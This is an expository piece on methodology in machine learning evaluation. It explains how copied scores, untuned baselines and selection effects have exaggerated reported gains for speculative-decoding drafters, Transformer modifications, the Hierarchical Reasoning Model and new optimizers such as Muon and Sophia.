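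Zhou and colleagues compared recent drafters in three stages. They first used the published results, then ran the released drafters in one software system, and finally retrained the drafters on the same answers generated by the target. At each stage they compared speedup, or how many times faster the target runs with the drafter than without it. The table gives the difference in speedup between the fastest and slowest of four drafters for the target Qwen3-8B.

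| Gap in speedup | Published | Re-scored | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 4.60 | 2.84 | 1.53 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended conversation) | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.23 |

A gap of 4.60 could mean that one drafter makes the target 6.6 times as fast and another makes it 2.0 times as fast. On GSM8K, re-scoring with a common measurement removed 38% of the published gap and retraining removed another 28%, leaving about a third. On MT-Bench, the same steps removed 38% and 46%, leaving about a sixth. A researcher who stopped after re-scoring would have reported a gap nearly twice as large as the retrained one on GSM8K and nearly four times as large on MT-Bench.

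Some of the measurement error comes from the speedup itself. Each published speedup is relative to the target's speed in that laboratory's own system, so the reference differs between papers. The rule for accepting a guess can differ too. Let p(v) be the probability that the target gives to token v, and q(v) the drafter's probability for it. Under the standard rule for randomly sampled guesses, the chance of acceptance is

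Σ min(p(v), q(v))

One version of the code for a drafter called Domino instead samples a token from the target and accepts the guess only if the two match. The chance is then

Σ p(v) q(v)

Suppose both models give each of two tokens a probability of one half. With the same drafter, the standard rule accepts every guess and the matching rule accepts only half.

Results for the individual drafters show what re-scoring can miss. These figures are acceptance lengths on GSM8K for a smaller target, Qwen3-4B. Acceptance length is the average number of tokens the target adds to the text per check. Both models always choose their most likely token here, so the two acceptance rules give the same results.

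| Drafter | Published | Re-scored | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-3 | 3.30 | 3.33 | 6.33 |
| DFlash | 6.53 | 6.23 | 8.05 |
| D-PACE | 5.54 | No released weights | 8.48 |
| Domino | 10.12 | 8.96 | 9.14 |

Re-scoring Eagle-3's released weights reproduced its published figure to within 1%, which would normally reassure a careful researcher, but retraining the model almost doubled that figure. The usual argument for trusting an inventor's own model doesn't apply here, because Eagle-3's inventors produced neither the figure nor the weights. The figure comes from the paper that introduced DFlash, a rival, and the weights come from AngelSlim, a Tencent project that also hosts another rival, DFlare.

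D-PACE uses the same network as DFlash but trains it with a different objective. When both were trained on the same data, D-PACE scored 0.43 tokens higher. Its published score is about one token lower than DFlash's, but the published D-PACE model was trained on 100,000 examples and the DFlash model on 800,000. A reader who compared only the published scores could wrongly conclude that the new objective does harm.

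The developers of one drafter, DSpark, had already trained it on answers to prompts from the collection that Zhou and colleagues used. Its acceptance length on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B hardly changed across the three stages (6.17, 6.22 and 6.21). This is consistent with training data explaining much of the change in the other drafters, though DSpark is only one case.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the narrowing. When the team retrained DCore, a drafter of its own, with three seeds, the average acceptance length varied by at most 0.03 tokens.

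The retrained comparison has its own biases. The team cut DFlare from seven layers to five to match the other drafters' depth, so its smaller size may explain part of its decline after retraining. They mostly kept each method's existing settings, so the baselines were retrained rather than tuned. DCore, by contrast, had an advantage because it came out of a design search on the same ten benchmarks that the team used for the final comparison. It had the highest average speed in 15 of 24 settings. Both target models belong to one family, so the gaps might shrink by a different amount in other families.

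### Accuracies stored in a model collection

Some researchers take baselines from a model zoo, a collection of many networks and their accuracies. This is convenient for automated searches, which may try hundreds of changes and would otherwise have to retrain the original network for each comparison.

Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) measured the error that copied scores can cause in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*. They had a language model write schedules that give different parts of a network different learning rates. It did this for 25 image classifiers from a collection, using CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. They later retrained the original versions of 19 of these networks and compared the results with the stored accuracies.

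For the four networks that the search had selected, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points below the retrained ones, and all four were too low. The 13 unselected networks and a small control group differed from their stored scores by only 1.4 and 2.2 points on average, in opposite directions. The collection as a whole was therefore not badly out of date. The trouble came from selection, as a simple split of the apparent gain makes clear:

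new − stored = (new − retrained) + (retrained − stored)

The first bracket is the real effect of the new schedule, and the second is the error in the stored score. A search for large apparent gains will favour networks where either bracket is large, so it tends to pick those whose stored scores are too low. In this study, an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 after retraining.

The team fitted a line to convert one kind of gain into the other. In percentage points, it is

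gain after retraining = 0.214 × gain over the stored score − 1.9

They summarize this as about one fifth of the gain remaining, but the line's constant term reduces the gain further. A stored gain of 8.9 points converts to zero, and one of 20 points converts to 2.4.

The line is also a rough guide. The correlation is 0.43, so it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation, and with 19 networks it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The team report a correlation of 0.75 between the apparent gain and the error in the stored score, but the error is part of the apparent gain, so some correlation would arise from arithmetic alone. They warn that the conversion comes from a single protocol and that other platforms need their own. The evidence that selection exaggerates gains is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it exaggerates them.

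A stored score can still help rank new schedules against each other, even when it can't show whether any of them beats the original. If a researcher tries several schedules on one network and subtracts the same stored accuracy from each result, any error in that accuracy shifts all the gains equally and leaves their order unchanged. Vysyaraju and colleagues did this with 99 trials.

Retraining the baseline does not always settle that question. In a separate experiment with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, a layerwise schedule finished 3.4 points above a freshly trained baseline after 100 epochs, but 2.4 points below it once the team had tuned the baseline and switched its optimizer.

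### How often researchers use weak baselines

Neither the drafter study nor the stored-accuracy study sampled a whole literature, so they can't show how common the problem is. The best count comes from a field where the baselines are standard numerical solvers rather than trained models. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems, usually with the aim of approximating the solutions faster than standard solvers do.

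The two authors found 82 articles that compared speed, or some stand-in for it, with a standard solver. In 76 of them, the machine learning method was supposed to be better. They checked these against two rules:

- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, so comparing a quick, rough answer with a slow, precise one could make a solver look much faster than itself.
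- The baseline must be an efficient solver for that problem. Some solvers are hundreds of times slower than the best available.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 had a strong baseline, and two were unclear. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the machine learning method. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is more reliable, though it depends on their judgment of what counts as efficient. When they were unsure about a rule, they generally counted the article as passing.

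The audit is evidence about how often researchers in one field choose weak baselines, not about the effect of training recipes, because a numerical solver has no training data or learning rate. One common fault was to compare a new method with the solver that had generated the method's training data, run at full accuracy. This shortcut resembles using a published score or a released model, because the researchers already had the solver running.

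Weak baselines also appear in research on language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, to improve reasoning. The baseline in these papers is the model before this training. In most of the seven, the baseline's score was well below the score in its developer's report or in standardized tests, and in several, the trained model scored below this corrected baseline. Seven popular papers are not a representative sample. Comparing the trained model with the corrected baseline may also repeat the original mistake, because the two scores may come from different evaluations, and a better evaluation might have raised both.

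## Transformer changes tested under one shared recipe

Retraining every model in the same software, with the same data and settings, avoids the errors that come with copied scores and released models. Two large studies, from 2021 and 2026, did this for proposed improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and both found that most did not help.

### The parts of a Transformer

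A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the layer computes three more lists for every token, called the query q, the key k and the value v. The weight that a token gives to token j is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. This function, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token separately. It contains an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, without which it could compute only weighted sums. Each step also has a residual connection, as in ResNet-50, and normalization rescales the numbers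 to keep them in a stable range. Researchers have proposed changes to all of these parts.

### More than 40 changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in the codebase behind Google's T5 language models. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They trained each variant to fill gaps in about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, but changed the optimizer for a few variants that trained badly with the usual one.

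Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly small changes, ones that added parameters or slowed the model down, or ones that researchers had first developed in the same codebase. The table gives examples. Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| | Kind of change | Parameters | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
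| Baseline | | 223M | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU activation function | Small | 223M | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMS normalization | Small | 223M | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Slower | 232M | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | More parameters, same codebase | 1,100M | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Synthesizer (one version) | Same codebase | 292M | 3.42 | 1.828 |

The mixture of softmaxes lowers the loss, but the baseline could process over 50% more text in the same training time. The Switch Transformer uses computing time more efficiently because it uses only some of its many parameters for each token, but it needs about five times as much memory as the baseline to store them.

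The success of changes from the same codebase is harder to explain. An inventor who develops a design in one codebase adapts it to details that a paper may not list, such as how the software sets the initial weights. Those details are part of the recipe, so a shared recipe can give a hidden advantage to designs that were developed with it. Coding errors are a less likely explanation, because Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that theirs was correct.

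To measure the noise in the loss, the team trained each variant five times for an eighth of the full length. The baseline's mean loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The team did not report a standard deviation for scores after further training. On one of those scores, SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, the baseline got 71.66. A variant with a different activation function, GeLU, had the same final loss but scored 75.79. Versions with 6, 8, 18 and 24 layers instead of 12 also beat the baseline, scoring from 73.55 to 76.45. Making the network shallower and making it deeper are unlikely to both help, so the baseline's score was probably low by chance. If so, the SuperGLUE results exaggerate how many changes helped.

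### Nineteen newer changes and a noise floor

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer changes and larger models. Their baseline follows Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and already includes SwiGLU and RMS normalization, two of the small changes that helped in 2021 and have since become standard.

The team tested 19 changes and a baseline, which they count together as 20 methods. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 23 billion tokens, with the same optimizer and learning rate and no tuning for individual changes. The team then averaged each model's accuracy on 12 tasks, most of them multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations or a short passage.

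To find the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three seeds. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points (0.0021 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1). They then expressed each change's score x as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

z = (x − 48.29) / 0.21

A change counted as different from the baseline if z was above 2 or below −2. The last column of the table gives results for changes also tested in a model with 3 billion parameters.

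| Change | What it does | Difference at 1.2B, in points | z | Difference at 3B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +4.47 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward step | +0.67 | +3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | +2.51 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes both before and after each step | +0.51 | +2.45 | +0.99 |
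| ReLU² | Uses a simpler activation function | +0.49 | +2.36 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lowers the attention scores of distracting tokens | +0.45 | +2.15 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines two changes | +0.34 | +1.60 | +1.69 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | Adds an adjustable gate to attention's output, plus QK-Norm | +0.26 | +1.23 | Not run |
| Softmax-Cap | Limits extreme attention scores | +0.25 | +1.18 | Not run |
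| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines two changes | +0.23 | +1.11 | +1.18 |
| Value-Residual | Mixes the first layer's values into later layers | +0.17 | +0.81 | Not run |
| GeGLU | Uses a close relative of SwiGLU | +0.05 | +0.20 | Not run |
| DenseFormer | Averages the outputs of all earlier layers | −0.20 | −0.97 | Not run |
| Diff-Attn | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.50 | −2.45 | Not run |
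| LayerScale | Multiplies each step's output by a factor that starts near zero | −0.91 | −4.42 | Not run |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second residual path | −2.03 | −9.79 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Replaces residual connections with attention to earlier layers | −6.11 | −29.47 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with input length | −6.21 | −29.94 | Training failed |
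| Sigmoid Attention | Replaces the softmax, so weights need not sum to one | −16.12 | −77.68 | −18.03 |

Six changes were nominally better than the baseline, six were worse and seven were indistinguishable from it.

The Softmax-Cap run is an informal check on the noise floor. With training inputs of 1,024 tokens, the cap almost never takes effect, so this run was practically a fourth baseline, and it scored 0.25 points from the mean. The baseline also scored almost the same when the team trained it on different hardware, 48.21% against 48.20%. Accuracy on individual tasks moved by up to 2.9 points between those two runs, so a small gain on a single benchmark would mean very little. The paper gives two accounts of the seeds, and in one of them the order of the training data stays fixed. If the order was fixed, the noise from all sources is probably somewhat larger than 0.21.

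### Why two gains survived the Bonferroni correction

With 19 changes to test, a few may pass the significance threshold by chance. Suppose that none of them has any effect and that each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 19 tests, each change needs a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the baseline's mean as the one observed, if the change does nothing. On a bell curve, this limit corresponds to a z of about 3, or a difference of about 0.63 points.

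Only Softpick and HybridNorm improve on the baseline by enough to pass the stricter test. QK-Norm's p-value of 0.012 would be fairly convincing if it were the only change tested, but it is too weak for one of 19 attempts. Of the six harmful changes, all except Diff-Attn also pass the stricter test.

The two surviving gains are less certain than the calculation suggests, because it treats the noise floor as exactly known when three runs give only a rough estimate of it. A t-test allows for this uncertainty. Comparing HybridNorm's single run with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with three seeds, and the t-test gives 0.0053. Multiplying by 19, which is equivalent to lowering the limit, raises this to 0.10. A t-test on so few runs misses many real effects, so the gains may still be real, but three seeds are too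 few to distinguish a half-point gain from luck when there are 19 candidates.

### What happened at 3 billion parameters

The team then tried 12 of the changes in the larger model, with the same settings. Nine of the 12 runs finished, and in each the change moved the score in the same direction as it had at 1.2 billion parameters. Seven changes again scored above the baseline, this time by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

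All seven leads are measured against the same single baseline run, so they are not independent evidence. If that run scored low by chance, all seven are too large. The average lead rose from 0.5 points to 1.2, which could reflect a low baseline score or a benefit that grows with model size. But even the smallest lead is more than four times the smaller model's noise floor, so chance is unlikely to explain the leads entirely. The three best models all contained QK-Norm, which is stronger evidence for that change than its p-value at the smaller size.

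HybridNorm, one of the two remaining changes, failed to train in the larger model. With each of three seeds, its calculations began producing invalid numbers between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked at step 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the normalization after the feed-forward step. Earlier research had found that this arrangement lets the variation in a network's internal values grow with depth, and the larger model has 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one.

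Three failures in such a narrow window probably weren't caused by a single unlucky seed. The proposed mechanism is less certain, because the size of the weight adjustments looked as steady as the baseline's until just before the breakdown. The larger model is also wider, and the team did not lower its learning rate. They acknowledge that a different recipe might keep HybridNorm stable. The result is a good reason not to add HybridNorm to an existing recipe at this size, but it doesn't rule out the design at this size.

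### A small rise in loss and a collapse in accuracy

Researchers often compare architectures by their loss on held-out text, which is easier to measure than accuracy on many tasks. In the 2021 study, loss tracked the three task scores fairly well (rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.87). But Zhao and colleagues found that loss could badly understate the damage from some changes to attention.

| | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
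|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid attention raised the loss by a reported 2.4% (2.3% when calculated from the table), but accuracy fell by 16 points. Random guessing would score a little over 30% on these tasks, so the sigmoid model did barely better than chance. AttnRes raised the loss by 13% but reduced accuracy by only six points.

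Sigmoid attention raised the loss by about five times as much as QK-Norm lowered it, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would still have correctly preferred the baseline to sigmoid attention. But they would have thought the failure was mild, when the model had nearly stopped working on the tasks.

The team suggest that sigmoid attention can't concentrate on a single token as softmax can. They point to LAMBADA, a task in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. They also say that the other 11 tasks lost only 3 to 8 points each. Together, these losses would lower the average by at most 11 points, but the reported drop is 16. The 18-point drop at 3 billion parameters suggests that 16 is the correct figure.

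Input length is another possible cause. Sigmoid attention divides each weight by the length of the input, and SSMax multiplies each score by the logarithm of that length. The models were trained and validated on sequences of 1,024 tokens, but most of the test questions are much shorter. Both changes could therefore behave differently in the tests, lowering accuracy without affecting the validation loss. Measuring the loss on short passages would be a simple check.

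### The limits of the 2026 study

Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover the main parts of the Transformer, not at random, and they limit the claim that most changes don't help to this set. Only Softpick and QK-Norm had three seeds at the smaller size. The study also used one collection of English text and one recipe, which puts a change at a disadvantage if its inventors recommend other settings.

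Some of the changes also differ from the published versions. The team left out the part of HyperConnections that mixes the parallel paths before each step, because their shared code did not give access to the necessary data. The two-point loss for HyperConnections is therefore weak evidence against the original design. They also simplified Selective Attention, but it still beat the baseline.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

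An architecture can also come with its own training procedure, which a shared recipe then has to include. One example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. It attracted wide attention by scoring 41% with only 27 million parameters on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Sapient emphasized HRM's brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details.

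ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on puzzles that are not public, which ARC Prize considered impressive for a model of its size. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the Transformer came within about five points of HRM.

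Even those five points may not come from the hierarchical design. HRM does more computation than a Transformer with the same number of parameters, and the remaining settings came from HRM's own system. The measurement is also imprecise, since a score near 40% on 400 puzzles has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Much more of the performance came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for revision. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered most during training. When ARC Prize allowed only one pass in the test, a model trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points. In this respect, the loop acts more like part of the training recipe than the architecture.

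The training data mattered too. HRM had learned from example grids for the 400 test puzzles and from 560 other puzzles. Without those 560, its score fell from 41% to 31%, twice the gap between HRM and the Transformer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other studies as also finding that the two-module design is not the main source of HRM's performance.

### A hybrid architecture that kept its lead

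Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. This takes less compute for long texts, but the summary can't hold every detail. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared hybrids with a Transformer at seven sizes, using identical data and optimizer settings. In the main hybrid, three of every four layers use a recurrent method called Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses attention. Another hybrid uses Mamba-2 for its recurrent layers. The scores below are in bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to questions on mathematics, code and general topics, so lower is better.

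| | 60M | 100M | 190M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 1.037 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 1.012 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the Transformer at every size, which would be unlikely if random seeds alone explained the differences. The settings build on those of Olmo 3, a Transformer, so they probably don't favour the hybrid. But its lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.013 as the models grew, and the Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at six sizes but trailed it at the largest. Testing at only one small size could have led to the wrong conclusion about Mamba-2.

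The models also differ in their number of parameters, because the team matched the number of layers and the width instead. At the nominal size of 760 million, the hybrid has 948 million. To allow for this, they fitted a formula for the loss to each architecture:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the actual number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. A model with a smaller B needs less data to reach a given loss. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Projections to larger models are less certain. For a training run of 10²² arithmetic operations, the formula predicts a loss advantage of 0.042 for the hybrid, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.14.

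Merrill and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a model of similar size. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. This comparison is less controlled because the hybrid used a newer data mixture and a different learning rate schedule. Better data alone could raise the MMLU score. The team say that an early run with the old mixture showed similar trends.

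The loss is a better indicator of the architecture's contribution. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. The formula from the small controlled runs predicts a saving of about 40% at this size, although for a different target loss. The two figures are close enough to suggest that much of the saving came from the architecture.

Why the hybrid does better is still unclear. Merrill and colleagues argue that it can represent problems that neither attention nor recurrence can handle alone. In their theory, this depends on negative eigenvalues, which let the recurrent layers swap stored items. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may conflict with their explanation.

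## Unequal tuning of the baseline: the case of optimizers

The Transformer studies kept the learning rate fixed while changing the architecture. That works less well when the new method is an optimizer, because two optimizers can need very different learning rates to perform equally well. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-50 to almost the same accuracy with two optimizers whose peak learning rates were 29 and 7. A fair test of a new optimizer therefore needs a tuned baseline.

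The optimizer normally belongs to the training recipe. In this section it is the method under test, and the recipe is everything else.

### How AdamW and Muon change the weights

At each training step, the software calculates the gradient g, which tells the optimizer how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The simplest optimizer subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v):

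m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with small gradients and weights with large ones.

AdamW and related "scalar-based" optimizers, such as MARS and Lion, treat each weight separately. Muon, SOAP, Kron and Shampoo are "matrix-based" and work on a layer's whole weight matrix at once. Muon averages the gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Its update is approximately UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths to one so that a few strong directions can't dominate the update.

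### How a small difference in loss becomes a large speedup

The usual measure of an optimizer is its speedup, based on how many tokens of text a model needs to reach a given loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a study first released in 2025, trained AdamW on several amounts of text D and fitted a curve for each model size:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

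When another optimizer reached some loss after D_new tokens, the curve gave D_AdamW, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The speedup is D_AdamW / D_new, so a speedup of 1.4 means AdamW needs 40% more tokens.

Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so this ratio is sensitive to small errors in loss. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. If a poor learning rate leaves the baseline's loss 2% too high, a rival with no real advantage can appear to be 1.4 times as fast.

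Comparing optimizers by token count also leaves out the time each step takes, which is longer for Muon than for AdamW. Wen and colleagues accept this because good software can keep the extra time below 10%, but it can be much higher. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters with Muon's standard code, and the optimizer took more than half of the training time. Muon reached a lower average loss than AdamW on the same amount of text, but a higher one in the same training time. The team warn that this may not hold for larger models or faster software.

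### The GPT-3 learning rate

Inventors of new optimizers have typically claimed to speed up training by 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues trace many of the larger claims to a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006, from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the peak learning rate alone made training with AdamW up to twice as fast.

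The effect on a claimed speedup is easy to calculate if all the token counts refer to the same loss:

D_untuned / D_new = (D_untuned / D_tuned) × (D_tuned / D_new)

The left side is the claimed speedup. The first factor on the right is the gain from tuning AdamW, and the second is the gain from the new optimizer. If the claimed speedup is 2 and tuning AdamW alone would have given a speedup of 2, the new optimizer contributed nothing.

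Tuning the learning rate does not always prevent the problem. The inventors of Sophia, an optimizer claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, tuned AdamW's learning rate. However, their software did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW's best learning rate was much lower on that text than on shuffled text. In the new tests, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters. Three of the four people who ran these tests had helped invent Sophia, so they had little reason to want this result.

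### Tuning eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with the same procedure, coordinate descent. They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper and chose a list of values to try for each hyperparameter. For AdamW, the hyperparameters included the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of warmup (the period at the start when the learning rate rises). They tried every value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and then moved to the next hyperparameter. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change lowered the loss by more than that amount. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

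In one example with AdamW, a longer warmup and smaller batches lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This reduction is only about 1%, but by Qiu and colleagues' conversion it is equivalent to roughly 20% of the compute. The search had started with a good learning rate, so a researcher who tuned only the learning rate would have missed this gain.

The team searched for the best hyperparameters at three model sizes (130, 300 and 520 million parameters) and four amounts of text. The smallest amount was about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio after an earlier study of how to divide compute between model size and data. The others were two, four and eight times as much. The team ran the full search in six of these 12 settings and searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale in the other six.

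Searching for the best settings for every optimizer at a fourth size, 1.2 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute. The team instead predicted them with a formula fitted to the 12 earlier results.

| Optimizer | Type | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Matrix-based | 2 | At most 1.4, and about 1.1 at 1.2B parameters |
| SOAP | Matrix-based | 1.4 | At most 1.4, and about 1.1 at 1.2B parameters |
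| MARS | Scalar-based | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for scalar-based optimizers |
| Cautious AdamW | Scalar-based | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for scalar-based optimizers |
| Sophia | Estimates the loss's curvature | 2 | None of significance below 0.5B parameters |

SOAP's inventors were among the few who had searched separately for good AdamW settings, and their claim was the closest to the new measurement.

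The matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a slight modification of AdamW. Muon reached a lower loss, but its test results were no better. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on ten tests and the AdamW model averaged 67.15%.

The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon led at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times.

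### Why rankings can flip before training ends

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but makes them overshoot, which keeps the loss higher than it could be. Most recipes therefore lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces both the overshooting and the loss. How much the loss drops depends on the optimizer and its settings, so an optimizer that is behind halfway through training can finish ahead. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell.

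Comparing optimizers in the middle of a long run is risky. Suppose a researcher plans to train on 100 billion tokens and compares two optimizers after 10 billion. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the result is weak evidence of how the optimizers would compare in runs planned to end at 10 billion. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

Even finished runs can mislead if they are short. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that a weight decay of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 for AdamW in every run except the longest. A short test would have favoured whichever optimizer had the higher weight decay.

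### An earlier case: LAMB and BERT

Weak baselines had already misled optimizer research before Muon. LAMB, the optimizer in the A1 recipe for ResNet-50, is a variant of Adam for training with very large batches. Its inventors used it to train the Google language model BERT and claimed that Adam could not match it with batches above 16,384 examples.

Nado and colleagues tuned Adam for this task, using the same form of weight decay as AdamW. The scores below measure how well the model's answers overlap with the reference answers on SQuAD, a reading test.

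| Batch size | Training steps | LAMB | Tuned Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |

The LAMB scores in the table are copied from the original paper, and LAMB was not retuned. The table therefore refutes the claim that Adam fails with large batches, but it does not show that Adam is the better optimizer.

The old Adam baseline also had two coding faults. AdamW's averages m and v start at zero, so they are too small at first. The standard algorithm corrects for this, but the BERT code left out the correction. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first update is then about 3.2 times too large, which can make early training unstable. The code also made the learning rate jump at the end of warmup. More than 3,000 copies of the BERT code on GitHub contain this second fault, so other researchers could easily have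 inherited the same weak baseline.

The team similarly compared LARS, a relative of LAMB, with Nesterov momentum, a much older method, on ResNet-50. The result depended on the shape of the warmup. LARS led by 75.97% to 75.79% when the learning rate rose in a straight line, but Nesterov momentum led by 75.92% to 75.69% when it rose slowly at first and then faster. These are medians over 50 runs, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. Someone who tuned the warmup for only one optimizer could have made either one win.

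### The disagreement over Muon and MARS

Two teams can both tune their baselines and still rank optimizers differently. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million parameters, their best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix, which both extend AdamW, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly ahead of MARS.

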